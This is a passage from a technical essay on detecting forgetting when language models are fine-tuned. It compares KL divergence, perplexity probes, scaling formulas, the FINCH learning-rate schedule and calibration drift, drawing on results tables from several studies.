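$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ also weights every outcome by how often the reference model would produce it. It is therefore hardly affected by behaviour the reference model would never have shown, which is why a model that wrote gibberish half the time could pass the fixed-text probe described earlier. The reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, does detect such behaviour. A team can estimate it by generating text with the tuned model, scoring that text with both models, and subtracting the tuned model's loss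 from the reference model's.

### How much the loss rises in practice

Bethune and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the rise in loss on pretraining text. Their 1,500 fine-tuning runs cover every combination of five model sizes, five amounts of fine-tuning data from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, five shares of injected pretraining data from 0 to 5%, and 12 domains. From each run they took the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text from the new domain. The formula is

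$$\Delta L = A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\bigl((1+Bf)\,N\bigr)^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $D$ is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $f$ the injected share. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each domain. More fine-tuning data means more forgetting, because the model takes more steps to reach its best point and drifts further on the way. Larger models forget less.

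For academic papers from arXiv, $A$ is 1,523, $B$ is 544, $\alpha$ is 0.74, $\beta$ is 0.30 and $E$ is 0.06. With 30 million tokens and the smallest model, $D^{\beta}$ is about 175 and $N^{\alpha}$ about 430,000. The fraction then comes to 0.62 and the total rise to 0.68. The same calculation for the largest model, and for both with 1% of pretraining data, gives these results:

| Predicted rise in loss | 41 million parameters | 1.27 billion parameters |
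|---|---|---|
| No pretraining data | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 1% pretraining data | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The paper doesn't state the unit, but it is presumably nats, because training software normally uses natural logarithms. If so, a rise of 0.68 almost doubles perplexity and a rise of 0.07 adds about 7%. These figures are approximate because the paper rounds its coefficients to two decimal places, and a small error in an exponent has a large effect.

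Injecting 1% makes $1+Bf$ equal to 6.44, so the model forgets only as much as a model 6.4 times larger would without injection. Using a hundredth of the fine-tuning data would reduce forgetting by about the same amount. The choice of domain can matter even more. For the smallest model with no injection, the coefficients predict a rise of about 1.8 nats after tuning on 30 million tokens of mathematics problems, which are quite unlike web text, and 0.17 nats after tuning on Wikipedia.

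The constant $E$ is between 0.05 and 0.06 in nearly every domain. Bethune and colleagues explain that restarting training at a higher learning rate undoes some of the benefit of lowering it at the end of pretraining. This would happen even if the team trained only on more pretraining data. In the largest model with 1% injection, $E$ accounts for 0.06 of the 0.07 nat rise, so a control run would reproduce most of it. A team with a limit of 0.02 nats would fail this model, although hardly any of the rise comes from the new domain.

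The formula's average error is 0.49% of the total loss. On a loss of 3 nats, that is 0.015 nats, more than the rise of 0.012 in the customer-email example. The formula is therefore better suited to planning a run than to judging a small change. It did extrapolate well. When fitted only to models of up to 334 million parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, it predicted the losses of larger models on larger datasets with an average error of 0.83%.

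All the models had 100 tokens of pretraining per parameter, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of longer pretraining. After very long pretraining, Marek and colleagues' small model couldn't learn Spanish without losing English, which suggests that size and longer pretraining may have opposite effects on forgetting. Bethune and colleagues also used only full fine-tuning, so their coefficients may not apply to LoRA.

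They estimate that the smaller models lost as much as 80% of their pretraining progress when tuned on academic papers. They calculated that figure from the pretraining loss, which they use as a stand-in for general knowledge. They didn't test the models on tasks, so their results can't show how a rise of 0.1 or 0.7 nats affects what the models can do.

### A ceiling on forgetting in one training step

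Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, derive a limit on how far the loss on old tasks can rise in a single step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L_{\text{batch}}$ the loss on the examples used in that step, then

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L_{\text{batch}}} + C_2\,\eta^2 L_{\text{batch}}$$

The proof starts from the fact that the average loss on old tasks can't rise by more than the largest change in the log-probability of any single answer. A Taylor expansion bounds that change by the learning rate times the size of the gradient, plus a smaller squared term. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's predictions and the training targets, and Pinsker's inequality bounds that gap by the square root of a KL divergence that is never larger than the loss.

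The theorem assumes bounded inputs and weights, smooth activation functions, and training with plain stochastic gradient descent, but the researchers used AdamW, a more complicated optimiser, in their experiments. $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the network and have no stated values, so a team can't use the theorem to work out how many nats to expect. The researchers also don't claim that actual forgetting comes close to the limit.

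The limit on forgetting may be loose, partly because it uses the whole batch loss, including the entropy of the training text. Suppose the fine-tuning text has an entropy of 2 nats per token and the model already predicts it as well as possible. The average gradient is zero, so there is no reason for the model to change, but the limit still allows as much forgetting as it would for a badly fitted model with the same loss.

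The researchers use the theorem to design FINCH, a schedule that sets the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the recent training loss, so quadrupling the loss halves the rate. They tested it by teaching models facts about 200 fictional authors. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B answered 83.5% of questions about the authors correctly but dropped an average of 9.6 points on four general benchmarks. With FINCH, it answered 83.3% correctly and gained 0.1 points on the benchmarks. A small fixed learning rate also reduced the benchmark drop, to 1.5 points, but accuracy on the new facts was only 65.8%. Llama-3-8B dropped 9.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.2 with FINCH. The paper also reports that FINCH better preserves calibration.

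These results support the schedule, but they don't make training loss a measure of forgetting. A high training loss combined with a high learning rate allows for damage but doesn't show that any has occurred. The combination can help a team decide when to run the probes. If the learning rate is constant, the limit is highest early in the run, so probing only the later checkpoints could miss the period when the model changed most.

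### Does divergence predict task scores?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that the KL divergence between the reference and tuned models, measured on the new task, predicts how much the tuned model forgets on other tasks. This would be convenient because the new task's data are always available.

Most of their evidence comes from a small image experiment. They trained a network to recognise pictures of clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, then continued training on the digits alone. The network answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even one. It could therefore solve the task perfectly in many different ways, some much further than others from its original predictions. Across about 500 runs and checkpoints per training method, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting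 ($R^2 = 0.96$). Other measures did worse:

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from reference to tuned, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ | 0.96 |
| KL divergence from tuned to reference, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between predictions | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

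They also tested the idea by intervention. For each image, they calculated the set of correct answers closest to the network's original predictions and used those as training labels. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which had otherwise been the better method. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the divergence was the only thing they had deliberately reduced.

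For language models, the $R^2$ between divergence and forgetting fell to 0.71. The researchers tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, varying settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and measured forgetting on six benchmarks. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating both the divergence and the accuracy. They didn't test the relationship in the largest models.

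Chen and colleagues tested this with two small instruction-tuned models and three new tasks: following explicit instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and reaching a target number by arithmetic (Countdown). They compared supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct answers, supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers, and reinforcement learning. Each cell in the table gives the KL divergence, then the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

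| Model and new task | Own answers | Larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
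| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

Divergence and forgetting have a correlation of 0.52 across all 18 runs, so a linear fit on divergence explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning had the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in every row. But between the two supervised methods, the run with the larger divergence forgot less in four of the six rows. Divergence separated runs that had changed little from those that had changed a lot, but it was a poor guide to which of two heavily changed models had lost more capability.

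The table also shows that no single divergence threshold indicates lost capability in every case. A divergence of 3.0 came with a 14-point drop when Qwen learned MMLU, while a divergence of 70.6 came with no drop when Llama learned Countdown. The Countdown figures are probably so high because the divergence is a total over each reply, so it grows with length. Dividing by the number of tokens would help, but tasks would still differ in how much change they require.

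In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on invented news stories or biomedical documents, using several fine-tuning methods. They compared the divergence per token on the training documents with the drops in scores on IFEval and on hard mathematics problems. All four correlations were positive for the news stories, from 0.22 to 0.54, but three of the four were negative for the biomedical documents, the lowest at −0.55.

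Each of these correlations was calculated from only six models, as the paper acknowledges. With six points, a correlation has to be above 0.81 or below −0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the eight is. The 95% interval for the lowest runs from about −0.94 to 0.47, which is compatible with no relationship or a moderate positive one, but not with a correlation of about 0.84, the value implied by an $R^2$ of 0.71. In addition, most of the methods were variants of ordinary fine-tuning. If they all moved the models a similar distance, noise in the scores could easily have hidden a real relationship.

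The experiments agree more on large differences than on small ones. They also bear on the dispute over reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that it causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and both attribute this to training on answers that the current model generates. In Chen and colleagues' tests, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each epoch.

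These three papers measured divergence on the new task or the training documents, where the model is supposed to change, and not on outside text, so their correlations are only indirect evidence about a forgetting probe. The instruction-tuning experiment by Zhang, Cao and colleagues is closer to such a probe. It measured perplexity on web text, which rose before the models lost knowledge.

### Alarms without lost ability

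A change of format can raise a model's loss without reducing its ability. Suppose a team tunes a model to reply in JSON, a data format that begins with a brace. The tuned model might give the first word of an ordinary article a probability a thousand times lower than before. That token alone adds 6.9 nats to the article's total loss, or 0.014 nats per token if the article has 500 tokens, even if the model predicts the rest as well as before. This per-token rise is larger than the one in the customer-email example.

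A change in output format can also lower benchmark scores, which makes their correlation with divergence harder to interpret. A model that puts its answers in an unexpected place will diverge from the reference model and score badly even if it can still do the task. After supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, a number puzzle, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 in a test of general conversation fell from 41.6% to zero. The model may have lost the ability to converse or begun treating every message as a puzzle.

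Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a drop in benchmark scores can reflect a mismatch in format as well as real loss. To look for a deeper change, they compared their models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs, checking whether paragraphs that were close together in the reference model stayed close after tuning. On a scale where 1 means no change, the similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, so supervised fine-tuning had changed more than the form of the answers. But a model's representations can change without the loss of an ability, and in the image experiment changes in activations explained only about half of the variation in forgetting.

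Loss can also rise because a model has become less certain, even if its most probable token is unchanged. If fine-tuning changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.65 and 0.35, the loss on the reference model's text rises by 0.054 nats, but a system that always takes the most probable token would still pick the same one.

### Damage that the average hides

A very small divergence can change a model's answer. If the probabilities of two answers change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the divergence is only 0.0008 nats, but the model now gives the other answer. Benchmark scores often depend on a few close decisions like this one, while perplexity weights every token equally, including the many that any competent model can predict.

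Forgetting rare facts has little effect on perplexity. Suppose one token in a thousand completes a fact that the reference model knows, and fine-tuning raises the loss on those tokens from 0.5 to 3 nats. The probability of the right completion falls from 61% to 5%, but the average loss over the whole text rises by only 0.0025 nats. The probe of 2,000 documents in the previous section could reliably detect a rise of 0.009 nats, so it would probably miss this one. An improvement of 0.003 nats on the remaining tokens would turn the rise into a slight fall. Averaging the factual tokens separately would show the full rise of 2.5 nats, as long as the probe text mentions those facts.

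A small increase in loss per token can mean a large drop in ability on tasks that need long answers. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens and every one has to be right. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of each correct token from 0.99 to 0.98, the loss rises by 0.01 nats per token, and the chance of a correct solution falls from 37% to 13%. The effect is usually smaller in real models, because they can word a solution in many ways and sometimes correct their own mistakes. Still, it is one reason a mathematics score can collapse while perplexity hardly changes.

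A change in perplexity or divergence is harder to interpret when fine-tuning undoes part of a model's instruction tuning. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared their models' scores with those of the base models the developers had started from. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B before and after ordinary fine-tuning on the invented news stories.

| Test | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | After the news stories |
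|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| Hard mathematics (MATH-Hard) | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 49.5 | 53.7 | 52.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 42.1 | 42.9 | 38.3 |
| Multi-step reasoning (MuSR) | 38.1 | 39.8 | 40.7 |

The skills that had improved most from the base model to the instruction-tuned one also fell most. Across the seven tests, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three of the models and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. These correlations are somewhat inflated because both differences include the instruction-tuned model's score. Still, the pattern also held in the other direction. On BIG-Bench Hard, where Qwen3-8B scored below its base model (47.4 versus 56.5),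 fine-tuning on the news stories raised its score to 53.9.

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on plain documents pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. Answer length may also contribute, since the three tests with the largest drops all require extended writing, while the others are mostly multiple choice.

If they are right, perplexity on web text could improve while a model gets worse at following instructions, because instruction tuning can raise that perplexity and a model that slips back towards its base version may reverse the rise. In the identity, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s\,\|\,q)$ shrinks while $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ grows, as happens with the tuned model that gives "colour" and "color" equal probability. The reference model's own chat replies, scored in the chat template, make a better probe for this kind of damage.

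## What a change in calibration says, and why it often appears without forgetting

If a fine-tuned model gets more answers wrong but stays as confident as before, it becomes overconfident, so a calibration probe can detect forgetting. But the probe can also flag a model that has forgotten nothing, because many kinds of fine-tuning increase confidence directly. How strongly a change in calibration suggests forgetting depends partly on whether the reference model was calibrated and, if so, why.

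### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Pretraining lowers a model's loss, and poor calibration keeps the loss higher than it needs to be. Suppose that on one group of questions, a base model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70%, counting every possible wording, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Reducing the 70% to 60%, and scaling up all the other answers to fill the gap, would lower the loss on each answer by

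$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023 \text{ nats}$$

The adjustment is the same for every question in the group, so the model can make it without learning which of its answers are wrong.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, build a theory on this argument. They consider adjustments that multiply the probability of the favourite answer by $e^{\tau}$ and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The value of $\tau$ can differ between confidence levels, and in the example it is about −0.44. If the model has confidence $c$ and is right a share $a$ of the time, the slope of the loss before any adjustment is

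$$\left.\frac{dL}{d\tau}\right|_{\tau=0} = c - a$$

When the overconfidence gap at a given confidence level is positive, a small cut in confidence lowers the loss, and when it is negative, a small increase does. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment can lower its loss.

The rest of the theory is less certain. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, which is plausible but unproven for real models. It also has to explain when the adjustment is easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely, it may have to change its probabilities from the first word, which could be "It's" or "The". The researchers show that this takes little extra computation if the network can already predict how likely it is to end up with its favourite answer, whether or not that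 answer is correct.

The theory therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It doesn't predict this for models that reason in writing first, because they usually can't predict their final answer before reasoning. Nor does it predict this for models trained to maximise a reward, because the argument depends on the log loss used in pretraining.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and grouped those with the same meaning. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group matched the correct answer.

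Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Base models that reasoned through the mathematics problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 samples.

The researchers also tested the proposed cause by training LoRA adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, without reasoning, the answers that each original model would give. Where an adapter matched the original's answers closely, the original tended to be well calibrated. This comparison has only 15 data points, and nearly all the poorly calibrated ones come from models that reasoned in writing, so much of the correlation may reflect the difference between reasoning first and answering directly.

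The theory covers only confidence measured from the model's probabilities or sampled answers, not confidence that the model states as a number, and only on questions that resemble the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, because its questions target common human misconceptions. A team that uses TruthfulQA as its calibration probe therefore can't assume that even the base model was calibrated.

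### How post-training raises confidence

Training with a reward favours more confidence than the evidence supports. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. Under the log loss, the best choice is to give A a probability of 60%. If training rewards each correct answer with one point, a model that gives A a probability of $p$ has an expected reward of

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p)$$

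which keeps rising until $p$ reaches 1. Many methods add a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, which keeps the probability below 1 but still above 60%. The best policy then multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is that answer's expected reward, and rescales them. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a calibrated reference model, A ends up at 92%.

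Supervised fine-tuning keeps the log loss, so the theory still predicts good calibration on questions like those in the fine-tuning data, but nothing in the objective protects calibration on other questions. Fine-tuning can also distort stated confidence, because a model trained on examples that all express certainty will learn to express certainty itself.

Self-distillation, which trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that has extra help, shows how this can happen. Zhang and colleagues print a teacher prompt in which the worked solution ends with "Confidence: 1.0". That number is reasonable for the copy, which has the solution in its prompt, but the deployed model learns to give a similar number without the solution. They prove that if the extra help raises the copy's average success rate, that rate is too high a target for the deployed model's confidence. This condition will usually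 hold, because training normally uses correct solutions.

Repeated epochs on a small dataset can cause overconfidence even without a reward or boastful examples. Once a model has memorised its training answers, further training can keep lowering the training loss by moving the model's confidence in them towards 100%. Suppose the model is right on 70% of new questions, and each answer is scored only as right or wrong. If its confidence on those questions rises from 70% to 99% while its accuracy stays the same, its average loss rises from 0.61 to 1.39 nats per answer.

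Nakkiran and colleagues use the same argument to explain why some image classifiers are badly overconfident and base language models are not. Language model developers stop training when the held-out loss begins to rise, but classifier developers often continue past that point to improve accuracy. A fine-tuning team that chooses its checkpoint by accuracy therefore works more like a classifier developer.

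### Before-and-after measurements from 2022 to 2025

The best-known early measurements come from models that are now several generations old. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that a model tuned on human preferences looked badly calibrated, but that setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. This suggests that training had mostly rescaled the model's confidence, which is not in itself a sign of lost knowledge. On a question with two options, for example, this rescaling would turn 70% confidence into 89%.

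OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an ECE of 0.007 for the base model on a subset of MMLU and 0.074 after post-training. This roughly tenfold increase is little evidence of which part of the post-training caused it.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, studied the stages of training separately. They tuned the base model LLaMA-7B for three epochs on instruction data from either Alpaca, which a GPT model generated, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They then measured calibration on ordinary text, on the names of people and things in Wikipedia, and on MMLU. Calibration got worse with more training in almost every group of runs, and full fine-tuning on Alpaca worsened it most. With LoRA, the ECE often rose by only about 0.001 over the epochs. Accuracy stayed broadly stable, so most of the change in calibration appeared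 without measurable forgetting.

After one epoch, however, the models tuned on OpenAssistant, and those tuned on Alpaca with LoRA, were better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA. The researchers suggest that these models had become better at following the test's instructions. They attribute Alpaca's greater harm to its repetitive examples, but they base this mainly on intuition and a plot showing that Alpaca's responses were more tightly clustered than OpenAssistant's.

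When Zhu and colleagues continued training the Alpaca model with reinforcement learning from human-style preferences, calibration hardly changed. This doesn't show that preference training is harmless. They used LoRA, which had also limited the damage during instruction tuning, so the small change could be due to the training method rather than the training stage. The starting model had also already lost much of its calibration.

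Nakkiran and colleagues later found evidence of the opposite. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, the model after supervised instruction tuning, and the instruction-tuned model after preference tuning with DPO, which trains directly on pairs of answers. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits their theory, since DPO is the only one of the three training stages that doesn't use the log loss. But each study followed only one family of models, and they measured confidence differently. One used the probability of a single token, and the other used 50 sampled answers. A team can't predict the effect on calibration from the name of the training stage alone.

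Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, studied when lost calibration can be restored. They attribute the loss to preference tuning that pushes nearly all the probability onto one option, and they divide models into two regimes. In the calibratable regime, further fine-tuning on questions from the relevant domain can restore calibration without reducing performance. Models tuned further for performance enter a non-calibratable regime, where the researchers add an ECE penalty to the training objective to keep the error low. How easily calibration can be restored therefore depends on how far the tuning has gone, as well as on how high the ECE is.

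### Comparing calibration with forgetting

Prashant and colleagues measured calibration and forgetting in the same models. They trained Qwen3-4B on chemistry questions, instructions in Galician or facts about fictional authors, using either ordinary fine-tuning or FINCH, the schedule that lowers the learning rate when the training loss is high. They asked each model to answer TruthfulQA questions and state its confidence from 0 to 100. In the table, Brier scores are multiplied by 100, and higher is worse.

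| Fine-tuning data | Method | Change in average of four benchmarks | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional authors | Ordinary | −9.6 | +14.7 |
| Fictional authors | FINCH | +0.1 | +9.1 |
| Chemistry | Ordinary | −10.9 | +1.4 |
| Chemistry | FINCH | −1.6 | +2.6 |
| Galician | Ordinary | −14.3 | +6.2 |
| Galician | FINCH | −2.4 | +3.3 |

After the model learned about the authors with FINCH, none of its scores on the four general-ability benchmarks changed by more than 1.4 points, but its Brier score rose by 9.1. After ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry, the model lost 10.9 points on the benchmarks, while its Brier score barely changed. A team relying on the Brier score would have investigated the FINCH model and approved the chemistry model.

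The paper also tests seven other fine-tuning methods on the same data. Across all nine methods, the correlation between forgetting and the rise in the Brier score is 0.84 for the fictional authors, 0.00 for chemistry and 0.30 for Galician. With nine points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the first is significant. In the Galician results, ordinary fine-tuning and one of the other methods have identical changes in truthfulness, hallucination detection and Brier score, which may be a copying error. A team could not have known in advance that calibration would follow forgetting closely for the fictional authors but not for chemistry.

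The Brier score can also rise because the model gets more answers wrong. When an answer with confidence $c$ changes from right to wrong, its squared error rises from $(1-c)^2$ to $c^2$, an increase of

$$c^2 - (1-c)^2 = 2c - 1$$

After training on the fictional authors, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 13.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 2.6 with FINCH. If the affected answers had a confidence of 90%, these falls alone would add about 11.1 and 2.1 points to the Brier scores. Changes in confidence would then account for the remaining increase of 3.6 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 7.0 with FINCH. On this assumption, FINCH disturbed the model's confidence more than ordinary fine-tuning did, and had the better Brier score only because it lost less accuracy.

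This split is an illustration, since it depends on the assumed confidence, and the accuracy figures may come from a different prompt than the Brier scores. But even at 100% confidence, the loss of accuracy would account for only 2.6 points of FINCH's 9.1-point rise, so most of the rise must come from changed confidence.

The theory of why base models are calibrated also doesn't cover this experiment, which started from an instruction-tuned model and measured stated confidence on TruthfulQA. The poor correlation with forgetting might not hold for option probabilities on ordinary questions, though some evidence suggests that accuracy and calibration can change independently there too. Zhu and colleagues followed a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through pretraining and found that its ECE on ordinary text soon settled at a low level while its accuracy kept rising. If a model can be calibrated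 while it knows little, it could presumably also forget a lot and stay calibrated, as long as its confidence fell along with its accuracy.

### Sequential training and "calibration forgetting"

Zhang and colleagues use the term "calibration forgetting" for when a model loses calibration but keeps its capability as it learns one task after another. They trained two instruction-tuned models by self-distillation on chemistry questions and software tool use, separately and in sequence. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in percent, then ECE, then SPR, the share of pairs in which a right answer has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one.

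| Model and test | Before training | Trained on the other domain only | Trained on the tested domain only | Trained on the other domain, then the tested one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 30.9; 0.587; 0.307 | 36.7; 0.599; 0.353 | 49.1; 0.486; 0.387 | 46.2; 0.513; 0.230 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7; 0.324; 0.396 | 66.2; 0.329; 0.166 | 67.6; 0.321; 0.085 | 64.7; 0.352; 0.000 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 33.8; 0.492; 0.488 | 32.9; 0.574; 0.287 | 45.2; 0.429; 0.397 | 42.9; 0.500; 0.262 |
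| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 54.4; 0.367; 0.351 | 50.0; 0.381; 0.360 | 67.6; 0.304; 0.503 | 69.1; 0.294; 0.349 |

After sequential training, Qwen's ECE on chemistry was 0.513, still slightly better than the untouched model's 0.587. The paper describes the 0.513 as a breakdown caused by sequential training, but the starting models were already so overconfident that they had little good calibration to forget.

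Ranking provides stronger evidence of harm. In all four rows, SPR was lower after training on both domains than after training on the tested domain alone. For Qwen on tool use, SPR fell to zero because the model stated 100% confidence in nearly every answer. Accuracy was at most 2.9 points lower.

"Forgetting" is a misleading name for this result because the last column gives each model's results on the domain it learned most recently. It shows that earlier training affected how the model learned the new task, but not whether the model retained its calibration on the earlier one.

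The column for models trained only on the other domain is more like a forgetting probe. ECE rose in all four cases, but three of the rises were between 0.005 and 0.014, which could easily be chance. Every tool-use accuracy is a multiple of 1/68, which suggests that the test had only 68 questions, so a single answer would change accuracy by 1.5 points. Only Olmo on chemistry changed substantially. Its ECE rose from 0.492 to 0.574 and its SPR fell from 0.488 to 0.287, while its accuracy fell by less than a point. After learning to use tools, the model became more confident about chemistry without becoming noticeably worse at it.

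Better accuracy can also lower ECE enough to hide a rise in confidence. A different self-distillation method, which uses the model's own successful attempts as worked solutions, raised Qwen's accuracy on chemistry to 80.6%. ECE fell to 0.157, even though mean stated confidence rose from 0.897 to 0.935.

Overconfidence isn't inevitable as models become more capable, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it persists. In their own results on the same chemistry questions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar accuracies of 72.9% and 71.9%, but ECEs of 0.080 and 0.278. Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 83.8% and an ECE of 0.027. All three have been through extensive post-training, so its effect on calibration must depend on how the developers do it.

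### Fine-tuning that improves calibration

Fine-tuning can also make confidence more accurate if the training data contain realistic confidence values. Zhang and colleagues changed their self-distillation method to provide such values. The model attempts each training question eight times, a program checks the answers, and the share of correct answers replaces the confidence value in the training example. If three of eight attempts succeed, the model learns to state 0.375 instead of a number close to 1.

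The table shows the ECE of models trained this way. The last column shows how well the improvement carried over to a domain not used in training.

| Model and test | Before training | Trained on the tested domain | Trained on the other domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 0.587 | 0.266 | 0.358 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.324 | 0.228 | 0.307 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 0.492 | 0.176 | 0.371 |
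| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 0.367 | 0.177 | 0.320 |

Some improvement carried over in every case, but the amount varied widely. After training only on tool use, Qwen kept about 70% of the benefit on chemistry. After training only on chemistry, it kept less than 20% of the benefit on tool use, a change too small to distinguish from chance on such a short test. Ranking was less consistent: SPR on the untrained domain rose in two cases and fell in two.

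Part of Qwen's improvement on chemistry came from a broad drop in confidence. After training on tool use, its mean confidence was 0.334 and its accuracy was 0.443, so it had gone from overconfident to underconfident. The average gap of 0.11 was far smaller than the ECE of 0.358, so its confidence was still much too high on many answers and much too low on others. Its confidence had fallen overall without becoming much better at distinguishing right chemistry answers from wrong ones.

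Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, also found that the benefits of calibration training transferred only partly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence more accurately, and its calibration improved in fields outside the training data, including medicine and law. However, training the model to rate single answers didn't help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right.

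These experiments, which deliberately trained confidence, show that calibration can improve for reasons unrelated to whether the model has kept its other abilities. A better ECE after fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that the model kept them.

### What calibration drift is evidence of

Any change in the overconfidence gap has two parts:

$$\Delta\mathrm{OG} = \Delta\,\text{confidence} - \Delta\,\text{accuracy}$$

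A 10-point rise in the gap between confidence and accuracy is evidence of forgetting if accuracy on the probe questions fell by 10 points and confidence stayed the same. If confidence rose by 10 points and accuracy stayed the same, the model still answers as many questions correctly as before. If both fell by 10 points, the model has forgotten something, but the gap hasn't changed. Calibration can therefore detect forgetting only through accuracy, which the team has already measured on the same questions.

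What a change in calibration means also depends on the type of reference model. If a base model was calibrated when it answered directly, a new gap between its option probabilities and its accuracy shows that fine-tuning has moved it away from the calibration it had after pretraining. That is good evidence of drift on questions the run may never have been meant to affect. An instruction-tuned reference model may never have had that calibration, and a change in its stated confidence may reflect only how the training examples expressed certainty.

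A fall in ranking is more serious than a uniform rise in confidence. The reference model could give its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. If the tuned model can't, it has lost a useful ability, even if it retains all its factual knowledge. The loss may be only in the confidence the model states. When Qwen states 100% confidence in every tool-use answer, for example, its token probabilities may still separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

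Calibration drift can do harm without any forgetting. Suppose a system shows users every answer with a confidence of at least 90% and sends the rest to a person for checking. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the system would show users 400 answers from the reference model, 48 of them wrong. After fine-tuning, it would show them 700 answers, 189 of them wrong, although the model's overall accuracy had fallen by only 0.6 points.

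## Confirming an alarm and finding its cause

When perplexity or calibration moves past the team's limit, the easiest check is to score both models again with the same script, because a changed template or number format can cause an alarm by itself. If the change remains, comparing the two readings can help the team choose what to test next.

| Perplexity | Calibration | Likely readings | Next test |
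|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No broad change, or damage that neither probe covers, such as in a language missing from the probe text. Accuracy and confidence may also have fallen together. | Compare accuracy on the calibration questions, then test the behaviour users depend on. |
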